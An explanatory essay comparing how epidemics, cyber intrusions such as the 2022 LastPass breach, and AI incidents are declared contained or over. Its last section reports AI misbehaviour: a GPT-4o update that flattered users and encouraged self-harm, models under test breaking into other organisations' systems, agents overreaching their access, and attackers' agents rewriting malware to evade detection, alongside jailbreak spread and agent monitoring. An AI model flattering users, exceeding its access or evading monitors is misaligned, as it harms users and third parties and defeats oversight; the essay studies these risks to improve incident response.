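Health authorities declare an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, which is twice the disease's longest incubation period of 21 days. If the last patient infected someone unnoticed, that person should fall ill within the first 21 days. If responders miss that person too, they have another 21 days to find the outbreak.

The length of the wait depends on the disease, so 42 days can't simply be copied into a watch period for AI incidents. *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak* (Djaafara, Imai and colleagues, 2020) collects the rules that authorities had used for other outbreaks. South Korea waited twice the longest incubation period for MERS, a respiratory disease. Authorities declared cholera over in South Sudan after seven weeks without a reported case, and yellow fever over in Angola and the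 Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) after six months. In a Nigerian meningitis outbreak, weekly cases had to stay below the alert threshold for eight weeks but didn't have to reach zero, which is a sensible standard for a disease that never entirely goes away.

For Ebola, official descriptions use the same 42 days but start the count from different events. When Nigeria's outbreak ended, the count began on the last day anyone in the country had contact with a confirmed or probable case, according to Infection Control Today's *WHO Declares End of Ebola Outbreak in Nigeria* (2014). Another explanation that WHO published in 2014 mentions the date when the last person with a high-risk exposure finishes 21 days of monitoring and tests negative. In WHO's *Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia* (2016), the count starts when the last patient tests negative for the second time. Djaafara and colleagues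 describe the same rule, except that the count starts at a safe burial if the patient died.

A hypothetical patient shows how much the starting point of the 42-day count matters. She falls ill on 1 March, enters an isolation ward on 5 March and has her second negative test on 16 March. If the count starts from her last contact with anyone unprotected, on the day she was isolated, the outbreak is over on 16 April. If it starts from her second negative test, the date is 27 April. If it starts when the last person exposed to her finishes 21 days of monitoring, on 26 March, the date is 7 May. The dates span three weeks, which matters in a country that may have closed markets and lost flights.

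"Contact" is also ambiguous. Nurses in protective clothing touch an isolated patient every day, and if that counts, the last contact may be close to her discharge. The test result is a better trigger in one respect, because a laboratory records its date, but it makes the wait depend on how the patient's illness ends. If she had died on 9 March and had a safe burial that day, the wait would have ended on 20 April, a week earlier than if she had recovered, though the people she infected before isolation would fall ill at the same time either way.

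### The chance that another case is still to come

The reasoning behind a waiting period is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that the last patient infects R other people on average, and that the actual number varies according to a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for events that happen independently at random. Suppose also that responders detect every case. Let F be the share of those infections that would have shown by now. On average, R × (1 − F) infections have still to show. A Poisson distribution with an average of m gives zero with probability exp(−m), so the chance that no case is still to come is

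exp(−R(1 − F)).

If a patient would infect 1.5 people on average, the chance that nobody else will fall ill is only 22% at the start, when F is 0. It rises to 86% when 90% of any infections would have shown, and to 98.5% when 99% would have. If there were two such last patients, responders would multiply their 98.5% chances together and get 97%.

To turn F into dates, responders need to know how long one patient's infections take to appear. Published models of Ebola use an average of 15.3 days between a patient's first symptoms and those of someone they infect, with a standard deviation of 9.3 days. With the same type of curve as in those models, F reaches 0.90 about 28 days after the last patient's first symptoms and 0.99 after about 45. If that patient recovers on day 15, the 42-day clock starts then and runs out on day 57, when F is about 0.998 and the formula gives a 99.8% chance that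 the outbreak is over. The 42-day wait therefore looks generous if every case is known.

Hart, Buckingham and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration*, reached a similar result for two real outbreaks in the DRC. Instead of the Poisson assumption, they used the more realistic one that most patients infect nobody and a few infect many. They estimated that when each outbreak was officially declared over, the chance of another case was 0.12% for an outbreak of eight cases in 2017 and 0.01% for one of 130 cases in 2020. If the authorities had accepted a 1% risk, they could have declared the first outbreak over 12 days earlier and the second 23 days earlier. Contact tracing records of who infected whom would have made little difference to these dates.

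However, Hart and colleagues didn't allow for undetected cases or late reports. A missed case matters because responders then count the days from the wrong patient. Suppose that on day 57, when they are about to declare the outbreak over, someone they don't know about has been ill for a week. For that person, F is only about 0.18. If that person would also infect 1.5 people on average, the chance of no further cases is about 29%, rather than 99.8%.

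Djaafara and colleagues included missed cases in their simulations of outbreaks resembling the West African Ebola epidemic. They varied the share of cases that officials detected, the value of R as the outbreak declined, and whether hospitals isolated patients perfectly or not at all. In most scenarios, after the usual 42 days, they were less than 46% confident that the outbreak was over. With R at 0.6, reaching 95% confidence took about 72 days from the last patient's first symptoms with perfect isolation and about 107 days with none.

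They recommended starting the clock at the last patient's first symptoms, because the wait then depends much less on how many cases officials miss. A preliminary declaration would come after 63 days, followed by 90 days of closer surveillance before the official end. For the invented patient, the 63 days end on 3 May whether she recovers or dies. In the scenarios with R at 0.6, 63 days is still too short by their own 95% standard, so much of the confidence that the outbreak is over has to come from the later surveillance. The result also depends heavily on R, which is hardest to measure when few cases are left.

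The 0.12% and 46% figures differ partly because the two papers make different assumptions about surveillance. Hart and colleagues calculated the risk if surveillance had found every case, and Djaafara and colleagues calculated how much the risk rises if surveillance missed some. A fixed 42-day wait is the same in both situations, which is the objection in *Real-time inference of the end of an outbreak*. A health ministry with good evidence that it finds nearly every case could reasonably declare an outbreak over sooner than one that misses many.

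"Over" can also be defined in more than one way. *Estimation of end-of-outbreak probabilities* separates the chance of no further infections from the chance that existing infections won't start a sustained chain. The second is always at least as high, because a further case may infect nobody else. The paper assumes that R returns to its old value once restrictions end. This seems the right assumption for a ministry about to lift them, since an R measured during a lockdown would make the decision look safer than it is.

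### Liberia, 2015 and 2016

WHO declared Liberia free of Ebola transmission in May 2015. The disease came back, and WHO declared the country free again in September, as WGBH's *West Africa is finally declared Ebola free for now* (2016) reports. Ebola returned in November. On 14 January 2016 WHO announced the end of that outbreak, and for the first time Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had all gone at least 42 days without a case. Liberia then had another outbreak, which WHO declared over on 9 June.

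By January 2016, WHO had identified ten flare-ups in the three countries that it considered separate from the original outbreak and that probably came from survivors. The virus can stay in the semen of a small number of men for as long as a year after they recover, and in rare cases they pass it to a partner. The waiting period began when the last patient's blood tested negative twice, but that test couldn't show whether the virus remained elsewhere in the body of somebody who had recovered months before. Liberia's officials had therefore not necessarily cut the waiting period short or overlooked an ordinary chain of patients.

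Djaafara and colleagues report that some flare-ups came 51, 68, 78 and 80 days after officials had declared an outbreak over. A longer quiet period would have been a poor remedy. Officials would have had to wait at least 122 days instead of 42 to catch the last of these flare-ups, and perhaps a year to rule out every survivor as a source. The country would have remained officially in an outbreak throughout, which damages trade and travel.

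WHO combined the declaration that an outbreak was over with a period of heightened surveillance. In Liberia, this period lasted 90 days and was meant to help health workers find any new cases quickly and contain them before they spread, according to WHO's *End of the most recent Ebola virus disease outbreak in Liberia* (2016). WHO's *End of Ebola transmission in Guinea* (2015) describes the same arrangement after Guinea's declaration in December 2015. A 90-day period would have covered all four of the flare-ups that Djaafara and colleagues dated, but it would miss a case in which a man infects his partner eleven months after recovering, so its length is also a compromise.

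This arrangement seems more honest to me than either a short wait or a very long one. People can go back to work because the known outbreak has ended, while staff remain responsible for finding the next case, a responsibility nobody had on the hill above Pacific Palisades.

The sources also differ on whether Liberia had one outbreak or several. WHO counts the flare-ups as separate and describes the virus as "re-introduced", so by that count the May declaration was correct. Djaafara and colleagues count three declarations before the outbreak was really over, which makes those three premature. If the virus persisted in survivors of the original epidemic, Djaafara and colleagues' description is closer to how the disease behaved. WHO's may still be more useful to a health ministry, because it lets officials record that they had stopped every known chain of transmission.

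### The 2026 emergency

An outbreak and an international emergency can end at different times. A "public health emergency of international concern" is a legal status under the International Health Regulations, a treaty on how countries respond to health threats. It leads to recommendations for governments, including those with no cases. On 17 May 2026, WHO's Director-General declared such an emergency over an epidemic of Ebola disease in the DRC caused by Bundibugyo virus. Two confirmed cases had also reached Uganda. According to WHO (2026), the epidemic didn't meet the criteria for the treaty's further category, a "pandemic emergency".

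Uganda's part of the outbreak ended first, and it was declared over twice. The country had 20 confirmed cases, 15 of them caught in the DRC. Its last patient left hospital on 16 July, and the government declared the outbreak over 12 days later, on 28 July, as allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reports. WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention declared it over on 27 August, once 42 days had passed since the discharge, according to Xinhua's *WHO, Africa CDC declare end of Ebola outbreak in Uganda* (2026).

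Between those dates, WHO's regional director for Africa, Mohamed Janabi, defended the government, arguing that people should judge Uganda by how effective its response was rather than by whether it strictly followed procedural timelines. But a good response isn't evidence that no infection is still incubating. On 28 July, less than one 21-day incubation period had passed since the discharge, so the government was relying on its contact tracers having found everyone. The response appears to have been very good, and no case turned up in August.

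The government also had reasons to want the outbreak declared over early. Some officials had opposed declaring it at all because of the damage to the economy, and in early August the United States still had travel restrictions on Uganda. A health ministry that wants flights and visitors back may be tempted to declare an outbreak over too soon, which is a good argument for having someone else make the declaration.

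None of this ended the emergency, because the DRC's epidemic kept growing. A WHO official told a briefing in August that the outbreak was over in Uganda but not under control in the DRC, according to KSL's *WHO says Ebola outbreak in Uganda is over*. By mid-November Kenya and Nigeria had also had cases and were counting down their own 42 days. On 18 November the Director-General determined that the emergency continued.

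As of 2 December, the DRC had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 confirmed deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The disease was actively spreading in 44 of the 69 health zones it had reached, and WHO described transmission as high and sustained. Health workers were following up between 79% and 84% of contacts each week, against a target of 95%. The number of active zones had fallen from 48 on 17 November, reported in an earlier bulletin, WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), but the country confirmed 937 more cases in the same period. A count of active zones, like a wildfire's containment percentage, can improve while people in the remaining zones are no safer.

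The November bulletin also suggested that responders were missing many cases. Of 720 deaths reported over three weeks, 452 happened in communities rather than in treatment centres. Many of those people had presumably been ill at home, where the relatives caring for them could catch the disease. Two provinces, Sud-Kivu and Sud-Ubangi, had gone more than 42 days without a reported case. By the simple rule their outbreaks might be over, but people can travel there from provinces where the disease is spreading, and insecurity makes it harder to look for cases in affected areas.

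An emergency can also end before the last outbreak does. WHO ended the West African Ebola emergency in March 2016, after 20 months, while urging a "high level of vigilance" (United Nations, *UN declares Ebola public health emergency over; urges 'high vigilance' against flare-ups*). Liberia's final outbreak wasn't over until June. Ending the emergency first was reasonable, because a small flare-up in a country that knows how to stop it may not need action from other countries. But someone who heard only that the emergency had ended could easily have thought Ebola was gone.

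### Measles elimination as a status that a country can lose

A country loses its measles elimination status if the disease re-establishes itself there. On 17 November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas, withdrew the status from the United States, Mexico and Bolivia. Canada had lost its status in November 2025. The United States had held the status since 2000, according to PBS News' *Can the U.S. regain its measles elimination status?* (2026).

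The United States lost the status because measles had spread there without interruption for more than 12 months, according to Inquisitr's *PAHO strips US, Mexico and Bolivia of measles elimination status* (2026). It had 5,412 cases in 2026, but the number of cases doesn't decide the status. A country could in principle keep its status with thousands of cases, if they came in many short outbreaks that each started with a traveller and died out, and could lose it with a few hundred cases in one unbroken chain. The practical test is whether the country still stops measles whenever it arrives, which is looser than Dowdle's definition, which requires zero infections in the area.

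The 12-month threshold makes the status slow to change. A country doesn't lose it over one bad winter, but measles can spread continuously for most of a year while the country is still officially free of it. Local case counts are more useful to a parent deciding whether to vaccinate a baby early.

The way PAHO made the decision has more merit. A commission examined the evidence and found that endemic transmission, meaning continuous spread within a country, had returned. PAHO's director, Jarbas Barbosa, accepted its recommendation, so the three governments didn't have to announce their own failure. PAHO now expects each government to produce a plan to stop the spread.

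## Contained, eradicated and resolved: the cybersecurity terms

Unlike a fire or a virus, an intruder in a computer network can notice the response and change tactics. The intruder may also have set up several ways back in, and responders must look for them on machines the intruder may still control. In the United States, the standard guidance on incident response comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. From 2012 to 2025, that guidance was NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, which divided the main part of a response into containment, eradication and recovery.

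### The 2012 guide

Containment means keeping an incident from doing more damage while the team works out a lasting remedy. The team might shut a machine down, disconnect it from the network or disable some of its functions. NIST recommended a separate strategy for each major type of incident, since an email virus and a flood of hostile traffic need different measures. It also told teams to consider how long a measure should last. Its examples ranged from an emergency workaround for four hours to a permanent solution, so a team can contain an incident with a measure that it plans to remove within hours.

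Eradication means removing what the attacker left behind. The team deletes malicious software, disables the accounts the attacker took over, and fixes the weaknesses that let the attacker in. To do this properly, it has to find every affected machine. In recovery, administrators return systems to normal operation and confirm that they work.

Suppose staff at a furniture company arrive on Monday to find the files on 12 of its 200 computers unreadable, with a demand for payment. This is ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can sell the victim the key. The attackers logged in through the account of a contractor who left last year. Before they encrypted anything, they copied the payroll records.

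The company's response team starts with containment. It disconnects the 12 computers and the main file server, and turns off remote login for everybody. It leaves the order system running, because the factory would stop without it. The damage on one of the disconnected computers then gets worse. According to NIST, this can happen when a malicious process keeps contacting another machine and, when it can't get through, overwrites or encrypts the whole disk. The attack can't spread from that computer any more, but the damage inside it continues, as it can in a contained fire.

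On Tuesday the team moves to eradication. It disables the contractor's account, removes the malware from the file server and patches the flaw that the attackers used to reach it. On Wednesday it begins recovery by rebuilding the 12 computers, restoring their files from a clean backup and changing passwords. Rebuilding the computers also removes any malware on them, so for them eradication and recovery are the same step. NIST allowed for this, noting that some incidents need no separate eradication.

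That afternoon someone finds the same malware on three sales laptops that had been out of the office. Under NIST's checklist, the team has to look again for other affected machines, then contain and eradicate the incident on those too. By the evening, the team is containing the attack on the laptops, still cleaning the file server and returning the first rebuilt computers to their users. If a customer asks whether the incident is contained, the answer depends on which machine the customer means.

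By the following week the team has finished with all 200 computers. The attackers still have the payroll records, and no work on the company's own machines can change that. NIST had a category for such incidents, "Not Recoverable", and gave the example of sensitive data that an attacker has taken and posted publicly. It saw little point in a long recovery effort in these cases, except to prevent a similar incident.

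### Activities without a finishing test

The cybersecurity terms differ from the wildfire terms mainly in that containment, eradication and recovery are kinds of work, while "contained" describes the state of a fire. NIST's checklist has lines for "Contain the incident" and "Eradicate the incident", each with a space to mark it completed, but it gives no test for when a team may do so. The terms also don't describe successive stages, as "contained", "controlled" and "out" do for a fire. The furniture company's team was doing all three kinds of work on the same evening.

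In its guide, NIST told teams to record the current status of each incident, giving as examples "new", "in progress", "forwarded for investigation" and "resolved". These are ticket labels, and they don't include "contained" or "eradicated". NIST didn't define "resolved" in that passage.

Leaving out a test for containment is defensible, because NIST wrote the guide for everything from a lost laptop to an attack that knocks a website offline, and any test that covered all of these would be too vague to settle much. The omission becomes a problem when a company says publicly, "We have contained the incident." While "We are working on containment" describes what the staff are doing, this sounds like a claim about the result, and readers will reasonably assume that someone has checked it.

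### The April 2025 revision

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is a complete rewrite of the guide and supersedes the old version (NIST, 2025). Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents in 2012 were relatively rare, usually narrow in scope and over within a day or two, whereas incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months. They left out most of the technical details of a response because these change too often for a single document to stay current.

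In the old guide, incident response was a cycle of four phases, one of which combined containment, eradication and recovery. The new version organizes response under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Containment and eradication now fall under "respond", and recovery is a separate function. The stages still overlap, because recovery can begin during the response.

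The wording now comes closer to describing a status. The framework lists "Incidents are contained" and "Incidents are eradicated" among the outcomes an organisation should achieve, but the notes beside them still describe activities. Containment "refers to preventing the expansion of an incident", and eradication refers to mitigating its effects, for example by deleting malware and closing the attacker's entry points. A team could follow every recommendation there and still have no agreed way to tell whether it had achieved either outcome.

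Sometimes a team diverts an attacker into a sandbox to watch what the attacker does. The 2012 guide called this "a form of containment", but in the revision Nelson and colleagues write that it delays containment, and warn that the attacker could use the time to break into other systems. The newer view seems safer, because a team shouldn't be able to report an incident as contained just because it is watching the attacker.

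Nelson and colleagues come closest to setting a test at the end of the process. The team should check a restored system for signs of compromise, fix the root causes of the incident and confirm normal operation before putting the system back into use. Someone then declares the end of recovery "based on criteria", which the organisation chooses. Two companies could therefore declare recovery over at quite different points, but each has to write down a standard that others can hold it to.

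They also explain why any such declaration can be wrong. Working out how far an incident reaches is often one of the hardest parts of a response, and a team that looks only at the machines it knows about may let the incident continue indefinitely on others. If the team only partly understands a highly sophisticated attacker's methods, it may even have to replace the hardware of every compromised system rather than try to prove that the old machines are clean.

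### Other attempts at a test

For worked procedures, Nelson and colleagues refer readers to the incident response playbooks of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the defence of American civilian networks. In these playbooks, which CISA wrote for federal agencies in 2021, containment has succeeded when responders find no new signs of compromise. If they find some, they work out the scope of the incident again.

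This is better than a box to tick, because new evidence can prove the team wrong. But it has the same weakness as counting days without an Ebola case. A team that has few logs, or looks in only one part of its network, will also find no new signs of compromise. A condition like the World Health Organization's requirement for robust surveillance would make a company describe where it had looked.

Under ISO/IEC 27035, the international standard for managing security incidents, the team decides after the first response whether the incident is under control. If it isn't, it goes to the people who handle crises for the whole organisation. The decision is still a judgement, but managers have a good reason to make it carefully, because wrongly deciding that an incident is under control also means not calling for help.

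The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) has the fullest legal wording. Once a final rule takes effect, the organisations it covers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. They must then send an update whenever substantial new or different information becomes available, or if they pay a ransom later. According to the text published by GovInfo, that duty lasts until the organisation notifies CISA that the incident "has concluded and has been fully mitigated and resolved".

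This is a demanding standard if the words have their ordinary meaning. The furniture company's incident has concluded once the attackers are out and the computers work. It is harder to say whether the company has "fully mitigated" the incident while criminals hold its employees' bank details. A strict reader might keep the incident open for years, while a more practical one would close it once the company had warned its staff and helped them protect their accounts. The practical reading is probably the only workable one, but it lets a company end its reporting duty while its employees may still be harmed.

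The company also makes this judgement about itself. CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), sets out how the agency would apply the law. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the proposal wouldn't require an organisation to tell CISA when it believes it has fully mitigated and resolved an incident. It has some reason to do so anyway, since the notice ends its duty to send updates. But if it stays silent, CISA can't tell whether the incident is over or is continuing and the organisation has learned nothing new.

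None of this is in force yet. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. CISA released a more detailed reporting form on 9 November, but the new questions Mascellino describes are about the type of attack and the attacker's behaviour, which relate to an incident's cause rather than its status.

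### The four labels on a status page

Most people who use online services have seen a simpler set of terms on the public status pages where companies post updates during outages. The usual labels are "investigating", "identified", "monitoring" and "resolved", and OpenAI and Anthropic have both used all four for outages of their AI services.

- **Investigating** means that the company knows about a problem and is looking for the cause. It promises only that somebody is working on it.
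- **Identified** means that engineers believe they have found the cause. The service may be just as broken as it was an hour earlier.
- **Monitoring** means that engineers have put a fix in place and are watching to see whether it works. This is a kind of watch period, but the label doesn't commit the company to any particular length.
- **Resolved** means that the company considers the service to be working again and has closed the incident. It doesn't promise that the same fault won't return, or that customers will get back any work they lost.

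These labels form a sequence, unlike NIST's three terms, but an incident can move backwards through them. If errors return while engineers are monitoring a fix, the company can change the status back to "investigating".

The labels work well for outages mainly because customers can check them. If a company marks an outage as resolved and the service still returns errors, many customers will know within minutes. They can't check a break-in this way, because a service can run perfectly while an intruder copies its data. The only people who could notice usually work for the company that has to report the break-in.

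### LastPass, 2022

LastPass sells a password manager, which stores a customer's passwords in an encrypted "vault". The customer opens the vault with a master password that the company never holds. The page *12-22-2022* (Toubba, 2022) collects four notices that the company's chief executive published about a break-in during 2022.

The first is dated 25 August. Two weeks earlier, LastPass had noticed unusual activity in its development environment, the separate systems where programmers write and test software. An intruder had used a developer's account to take some source code and technical information. LastPass reported that "we have achieved a state of containment" and that it saw no further evidence of unauthorised activity. It didn't recommend that customers do anything.

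The second notice, on 15 September, announced that LastPass and the security firm Mandiant had completed their investigation. LastPass said that the intruder had been active for four days in August, and that its security team had detected the activity and "then contained the incident". It reported no evidence of activity outside those four days or of any access to customer data.

On 30 November LastPass disclosed that someone had used information from the August incident to get into a cloud storage service and reach some customer information. On 22 December it disclosed that the intruder had used the stolen source code and technical information to target another employee, obtained credentials and keys from that employee, and used them to copy a backup of customers' vaults. Usernames, passwords and notes in the vaults were encrypted, but website addresses were not.

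Toubba (2023), in *03-01-2023*, gave the fullest account the following March. He acknowledged that LastPass had "declared this incident closed" before it learned that the stolen information had helped the attacker choose targets and start the second incident. In August, the attacker had taken 14 of the company's 200 code repositories, which included scripts containing passwords, keys and certificates for its internal systems. The attacker then targeted a senior engineer, using a flaw in another company's software to get malware past the existing controls and reach the backups.

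LastPass had done much of what NIST recommends. It scrapped the whole development environment and built a new one, which is about as thorough as eradication gets. It also brought in outside investigators and added monitoring. If "the incident" means an intruder in the development environment, LastPass probably did contain it. But the containment covered only that environment, and the intruder had already taken useful material from it. The containment failed under Nelson and colleagues' later definition, which requires the team to prevent the incident from expanding.

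The dates make the claim look even weaker. Toubba wrote in March 2023 that LastPass had seen no activity by the attacker since 26 October 2022, nearly six weeks after the notice that described the incident as contained. ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* reports that the British regulator placed both incidents within two days in August. If so, the second had probably begun before LastPass published its first notice. LastPass may have been sincere in saying that it saw no further evidence of unauthorised activity, and its statement would have met CISA's test, even with the intruder already active elsewhere.

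LastPass could have written a more useful notice in September with only the facts it had already published:

> We have seen no sign of the intruder in our development systems since August. The intruder still has copies of some of our source code and technical information, and could use them to attack our staff or our other systems. We are watching for this.

The notice separates what LastPass had stopped from what it hadn't without needing the word "contained". It would have given business customers a reason to stay alert through the autumn.

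### What the intruder still has

Removing an intruder from a network doesn't make the stolen material harmless, but the company can make some of it useless by changing stolen passwords and cancelling stolen certificates. Security teams call this rotating secrets. An incident involving stolen secrets shouldn't count as contained until the company has rotated every secret the intruder might have reached. After the August break-in, LastPass rotated "all relevant cleartext secrets", meaning those stored unencrypted, and any exposed certificates.

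Rotation doesn't undo what a thief has learned about how a company's systems fit together or which engineers hold important keys, and that kind of knowledge helped the attacker pick the next target. Encryption protects stolen data only while the thief lacks the key. In the second incident, the intruder took an encrypted database that held copies of the codes customers used as a second login step, along with its key, which LastPass had stored separately.

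The vaults were a harder problem. Each was protected by its owner's master password, and a thief with a copy could try guesses for as long as they liked, with no login page to lock them out. LastPass estimated that guessing would take millions of years for customers who had followed its default settings, but warned that other customers' passwords might need far fewer attempts. Changing the master password afterwards wouldn't help, since the stolen copy would still open with the old one. A worried customer had to change the password for every website in the vault.

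Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2025) fined LastPass's UK arm £1.2 million and found that the two incidents together had let the hacker take personal information on up to 1.6 million UK users. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) dates the first report of this breach to 30 November 2022, more than three months after LastPass publicly said it had achieved containment. LastPass describes two separate incidents, one of which it had closed. The regulator's view is more useful to customers because the loss of their data depended on both incidents.

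Accounts of what happened to the vaults are hard to reconcile. According to ICO's *LastPass UK Ltd* (2025), the most sensitive data in them "remained encrypted at all times", even after the theft. But TechRadar's *ICO levies £1.2 million fine against LastPass* reports that researchers have linked a series of six-figure cryptocurrency thefts to the breach, and ITPro reports that customers were still affected in December 2024. The researchers' link doesn't prove that anyone opened a vault. The regulator could establish that the copies were encrypted when they left LastPass, but it is hard to see how anyone could confirm what a thief later did with them on a private computer.

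By then LastPass had gone more than two years without reporting any sign of the attacker in its systems. On a status page, the incident would long since have been marked resolved. But a customer with a weak master password who hadn't changed their website passwords since 2022 still needed to change them.

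## What spreads in an AI incident and what could stop it

Before an AI company can call an incident contained, it has to work out what could spread and what a barrier would have to block, which depends on the kind of incident. Fire crews, epidemiologists and network defenders already know what they have to block, because fire moves through fuel, a virus moves between people and an intruder moves between machines.

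| Kind of incident | What spreads | Path | Available barrier | Who can put it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty product | Harmful outputs | From the product to each person who uses it | Withdraw the model, go back to an earlier version or switch off a feature | The provider, or a business for its own customers |
| Jailbreak | A technique | From person to person, and from one model to another | A classifier that blocks the request or the answer | Each provider, for its own models |
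| Misuse | The activity of the person or group behind it | Across accounts and providers | Account bans, identity checks, warnings to other providers | Each provider, for its own service |
| Agent outside its limits | Access to systems | Through passwords, keys, network connections and tools | Revoke the credentials, cut the connection or stop the agent | Whoever runs the agent, and the owners of the systems it reached |

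None of these has a boundary that anyone can measure. A provider can search its logs for accounts that sent a certain prompt, but it can't count the people who have read the prompt in a group chat, or the rewordings nobody has tried yet. So if a company announced that it had contained 80% of a jailbreak, nobody could identify the remaining 20%.

### One fix for every user

When a company runs a model on its own computers, a single change can reach every user at once, and the company can return to an earlier version. This is a large advantage over fire crews, who can't restore burned land. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version.

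A bad update can reach every user on the day of its release, whereas a fire starts in one place and moves outward, which gives crews some chance of getting ahead of it. After the release, the number of people who have had a bad answer grows. For a faulty product, "contained" can therefore only mean that the product has stopped giving people new harmful outputs. The company's choice of fix also matters, because going back to an earlier version removes everything the update introduced, while a filter catches only the bad answers its engineers thought of.

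### Techniques that nobody can recall

A jailbreak passes from person to person like an infection, but someone who has learned one can keep spreading it indefinitely, whereas an Ebola patient in most cases stops infecting others after recovering or dying. One person can teach a jailbreak to ten thousand strangers with a single post. Jailbreaks also have no incubation period that could set the length of a watch period, because a wording can sit in an archive for two years before anyone tries it.

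Whole attack methods spread in the same way. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out cyberattacks with little human help. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), every class of attacker the company has since investigated, including lone individuals, works like this, and free software reproduces much of the method. Banning the first group's accounts couldn't have stopped the method from spreading, because the later attackers didn't need those accounts.

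The practical place for a barrier is therefore the model. If a model has a classifier that recognises a jailbreak, people can go on sharing the wording, but it no longer works on that model. The classifier protects only the models that have it, and a reworded version may get past it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Searching on the closed model itself is harder because its provider may be watching. If attackers practise on an open-weight model instead, the provider may not see a technique until they have perfected it.

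### Adversaries who go around the barrier

Unlike a fire, people misusing a model look for gaps in the controls meant to stop them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns in which, according to the company, rival AI laboratories used answers from its model, Claude, to train other models. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The laboratories bought access through resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. During one campaign, Anthropic released a new model, and the people running the campaign redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

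Bans still make such campaigns harder. Across all three, the 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. If Anthropic had banned 95% of the accounts and nobody had replaced them, the remaining 1,200 would each have needed more than 13,000 exchanges to reach the same total, and such heavy use is easier to spot. But "95% of accounts banned" would be a poor measure of containment, because the people behind a campaign can open more accounts and the provider can't count accounts it hasn't yet recognised as fraudulent.

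Criminals may also use somebody else's account. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals who attacked several organisations using a stolen API key, a code that lets a customer's software use the model, for about three weeks. The way to cut off their access was to revoke the key, but first someone had to notice that the customer wasn't the one using it.

Attackers can now automate part of this adaptation. Anthropic also describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware. If they had, the agents rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. A barrier that relies on recognising specific malware may therefore hold only until the agents have rewritten that malware.

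An AI provider cannot act against an attacker on another company's service, but it can warn that company. Anthropic shares technical signs of the distillation campaigns with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. Some of its industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Until those companies act, the most Anthropic could accurately report is that a campaign has stopped on Claude.

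### Agents and the people downwind

Access is the easiest of the four to picture with a boundary, because an agent can reach only the systems that its credentials, tools and connections allow. But it may use its first access to get more. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) point out in *AIR* that an agent's side effects build up across steps and tools, which complicates containment.

One response system runs inside the agent's cycle of planning and acting. Developers write its rules in near-ordinary English. In one example, each time the agent runs Python code, the agent checks whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If so, it deletes the copy, confirms that no other sensitive files are exposed and abandons its task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future. In tests on three types of agent, the system detected more than 90% of incidents, and its success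 rates for repairing the damage and preventing a repeat were above 95%.

Those are good results for agents that make mistakes. They provide much less evidence about an agent that is hiding something or being steered by an attacker, because the agent itself does the checking and clean-up. Deleting the copied file also achieves little if the agent has already emailed it to someone.

*Downwind of the Labs* (Mogull, 2026) gives nearly the opposite advice, that companies should assume an agent is hostile, monitor it without relying on its own logs and keep a kill switch that works without its cooperation. Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, was writing after several AI companies disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. He compares these break-ins to accidents with hazardous materials. Crews who respond to chemical leaks learn to park uphill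 and upwind, and to work out where the plume is going before they treat patients.

His main point is that the organisations the escaped models attacked, like people harmed by a neighbouring chemical plant, had no contract with the source of the harm. When a cloud service fails, the affected businesses have at least chosen to use it. The owners of the roughly 8.5 million computers disabled by a faulty CrowdStrike update had likewise chosen to use the security company's software.

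The comparison with a gas leak also helps decide what a status should cover. A plant manager can close a leaking valve and truthfully report that the leak has stopped while the gas is still over the town. A company can stop its agent while the passwords the agent copied still work. The company and the owners of the systems those passwords open therefore need to report separately, just as somebody has to measure the air in the town before calling it safe. The comparison fails on distance, because gas thins as it drifts, while a copied password works just as well however far it spreads.

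### Open-weight models

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a company that hosts a model can monitor use, limit how fast people send requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. It has none of these powers over downloaded copies. OpenAI could roll back its GPT-4o update, but Casper and colleagues note that it could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. They know of no reliable way to stop people using and sharing existing copies.

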